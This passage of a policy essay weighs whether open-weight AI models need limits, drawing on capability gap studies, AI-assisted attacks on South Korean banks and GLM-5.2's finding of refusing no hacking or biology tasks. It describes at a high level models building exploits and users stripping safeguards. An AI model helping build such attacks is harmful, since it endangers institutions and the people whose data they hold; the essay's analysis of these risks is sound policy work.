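7. Compare the speaker's position before and after its interest changed. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, before he had a company to protect, which is some evidence that he means what he says. But this step tests sincerity, and an insincere speaker can be right. DuPont's position on CFCs moved with its expected profits. Someone who therefore dismissed its support for limits as a sales tactic might have doubted that the ozone layer was in danger, just as the evidence was becoming very strong.

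8. Look for agreement among parties with opposed interests. Engineers from AT&T, Xerox and Univac agreed that careless connections would harm the telephone network and that certification could prevent it. The parties have to be opposed on the question at issue, however. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI compete for customers, but all of them could save money if everyone trained less. Their joint support for slowing down is weaker evidence of danger than the list of rivals suggests.

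9. Apply the same standard to those arguing the other way. A reader who discounts the drivers' warnings because of their jobs should also notice that Waymo supplies the mileage figures behind its crash rates. Demanding equal proof from both sides can still be unfair. Kehoe asked everyone for data, but his critics had far less money to collect it than the lead industry did.

### Britain's red flag law

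Accusations of capture need checking too, because a company that dislikes a rule can gain by claiming that it serves someone else's interests. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws. Many people remember these laws for requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of every car. In a common version of the story, railways and coach owners got the rule passed to hold back a better product.

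In *The red flag (not that one)*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), corrects the history of the red flag laws. The laws dealt with steam traction engines, which moved between farms and might frighten horses. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. It repealed the rest in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. A small lobby of wealthy owners and manufacturers helped speed the repeal, so the lobbying Quiggin describes was for fewer rules.

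Even with that correction, the first motorists had a real grievance, because someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle until 1896, though without a flag. Railways also competed with steam road vehicles and may have lobbied against them. But anyone who calls this capture has to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which includes showing that the public would have been better off without the rule at a time when horses filled the roads.

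In 1931 Britain abolished its speed limit for cars. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. Britain set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent in a year. The limit may not explain the whole drop, since compulsory driving tests began the same year.

Quiggin ends by telling readers to "disregard the self-interested advocacy" of people like Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which is Bulver's mistake. Andreessen claims in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. This is too sweeping, but keeping Waymo's cars off the road probably does get people hurt, and a reader who ignored Andreessen would miss that.

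### Do open-weight models need limits?

The nine steps are more useful on an unsettled dispute. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report that open-weight models from China were spreading through American business and becoming dangerous.

The safety argument, leaving aside who makes it, is roughly that governments should limit some open-weight models because the models can find and exploit software flaws well enough to help criminals, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the models. The committees also worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, that Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models, and that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. These may be good reasons for a policy, but they need separate evidence,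 because a model could be useless to hackers and still make American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers.

Closed developers would gain a lot from limits on open-weight models, because those models are so cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. If the limits covered only Chinese models, American developers of open-weight models would gain too.

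Customers of open models would lose. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Competition might also suffer. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training is very expensive and serving one more customer costs very little. They thought open models eased that problem but made abuse more likely.

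#### How far behind the open models are

Outsiders can check this hazard claim better than most claims about AI, since anyone with enough computing power can download the models and test them. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and tested them on simulated company networks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found it about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

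Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the gap between open and closed models, including one for GLM-5.3, which followed in August. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was wider when the test questions were private. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, which would make those models look better than they are.

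| Who measured | What they measured | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
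| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months doesn't support that claim, though AISI's shorter estimate does. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the lag only determines how long defenders have to prepare. Closed models became much better at hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same level between August and November.

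AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump. By September, an American developer that the committees do not name had reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That developer may well compete with Z.ai, so its report alone is weak evidence. But Epoch AI found something similar in its own test. GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

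#### What attackers have done with them

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), citing research by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese hacking tool, and ran it mainly on an open-weight DeepSeek model.

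But the attacker also used Grok, a closed model from xAI, and asked Anthropic's Claude to find Telegram groups where stolen data might sell. A separate campaign against governments and financial firms, which researchers discovered in June, combined Claude Code with DeepSeek (SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026)). These cases show that open-weight models are useful to criminals, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. It would help to know how the Korean attacker accessed the DeepSeek model, because a company that hosts a model can monitor and ban its users even if the weights are public.

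The number of victims is also easy to overstate. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, but researchers had confirmed that it got beyond the initial break-in at only nine. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. AI may have caused the increase, or the groups may have expanded for other reasons and adopted AI as they grew.

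The claim that nobody can undo a release is better supported. ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) describes a November FBI warning that copies and a paid edition were still in use. ARTEX is a program that directs models, not a model itself, but people can copy published weights just as freely.

Both sides probably have evidence they would rather not publish. A closed developer has records of how often criminals use its models, which would show whether open models add much risk. Security companies sell protection, so they have more reason to publicise an AI-assisted attack that worked than one that failed. A developer of open models has little reason to advertise weak safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's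 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed but found that they allowed help with building attacks.

#### Rules that depend on nationality

The proposed American remedies mostly treat Chinese and American models differently. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use a Chinese model. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) also lists limits on government purchases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe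 harbour for American developers who publish weights.

These measures make some sense if the worry is dependence on China or hidden flaws in Chinese models, but they do very little about hacking. A criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a notice on Airbnb's website wouldn't stop them. The distinction between Chinese and American models therefore reflects market competition rather than the risk of hacking. A rule based on measured hacking ability would target that risk, and would sometimes apply to American open models too.

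A power to block releases would come closer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given the government this power. It matters most for open-weight models because no one can stop them after publication. But an American agency can't order Z.ai not to publish in China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain points. If the United States blocked only its own open models, attackers would use the Chinese ones.

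As a narrower remedy, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable hacking models by requiring organisations to register to use them. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer just to install an update. A longer delay for models that do better on hacking tests would give defenders more time and still let the developer publish the weights.

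Better defences would help against attackers whatever model they use. The Firefox attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which browser makers can shorten. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the bank attacks, the head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted failures in "some very basic areas". He also wanted to relax rules that keep banks' networks separate, so that banks could use AI to defend themselves. That might help, but connecting a bank to outside services also gives attackers another way in.

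#### Old warnings and a warning from Z.ai

OpenAI's past behaviour gives some evidence about closed developers' motives. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It had no commercial model to protect then, so worries about publishing weights predate today's competition. But it released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The episode suggests that the concern was sincere, but also that it was close to a false alarm.

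Z.ai is a more credible source, because it gains when people download its models. In August it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. The warning isn't a pure statement against interest, because it was also good advertising and a two-week delay did Z.ai little harm. It counts for more because Epoch's tests of the same model support it.

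People who defend open weights deserve the same scrutiny. Some of their claims are easy to confirm. AISI, which has no model to sell, agrees that open models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that needs the weights. Open models also have low prices, but those prices don't include what a bank's customers lose when a thief uses the model. Defenders who call every limit regulatory capture have to explain why a delay based on test results would serve closed developers and not the public.

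The evidence for the hacking hazard is therefore fairly strong. It supports testing open-weight models before release and delaying those that score highest, whichever country they come from, but it doesn't justify a general limit on open-weight models. Since the best open models are Chinese, most of the benefit would depend on China's cooperation. Z.ai's voluntary delay is a small reason to think some cooperation is possible.

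Evidence about biological weapons could change this conclusion. AISI's study covered only hacking, and SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused no biology tasks doesn't show that its answers would help anyone make a weapon. If independent tests found that an open model could give an amateur that help, the case for keeping such models' weights private for good would be much stronger. Software companies can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population takes far longer.
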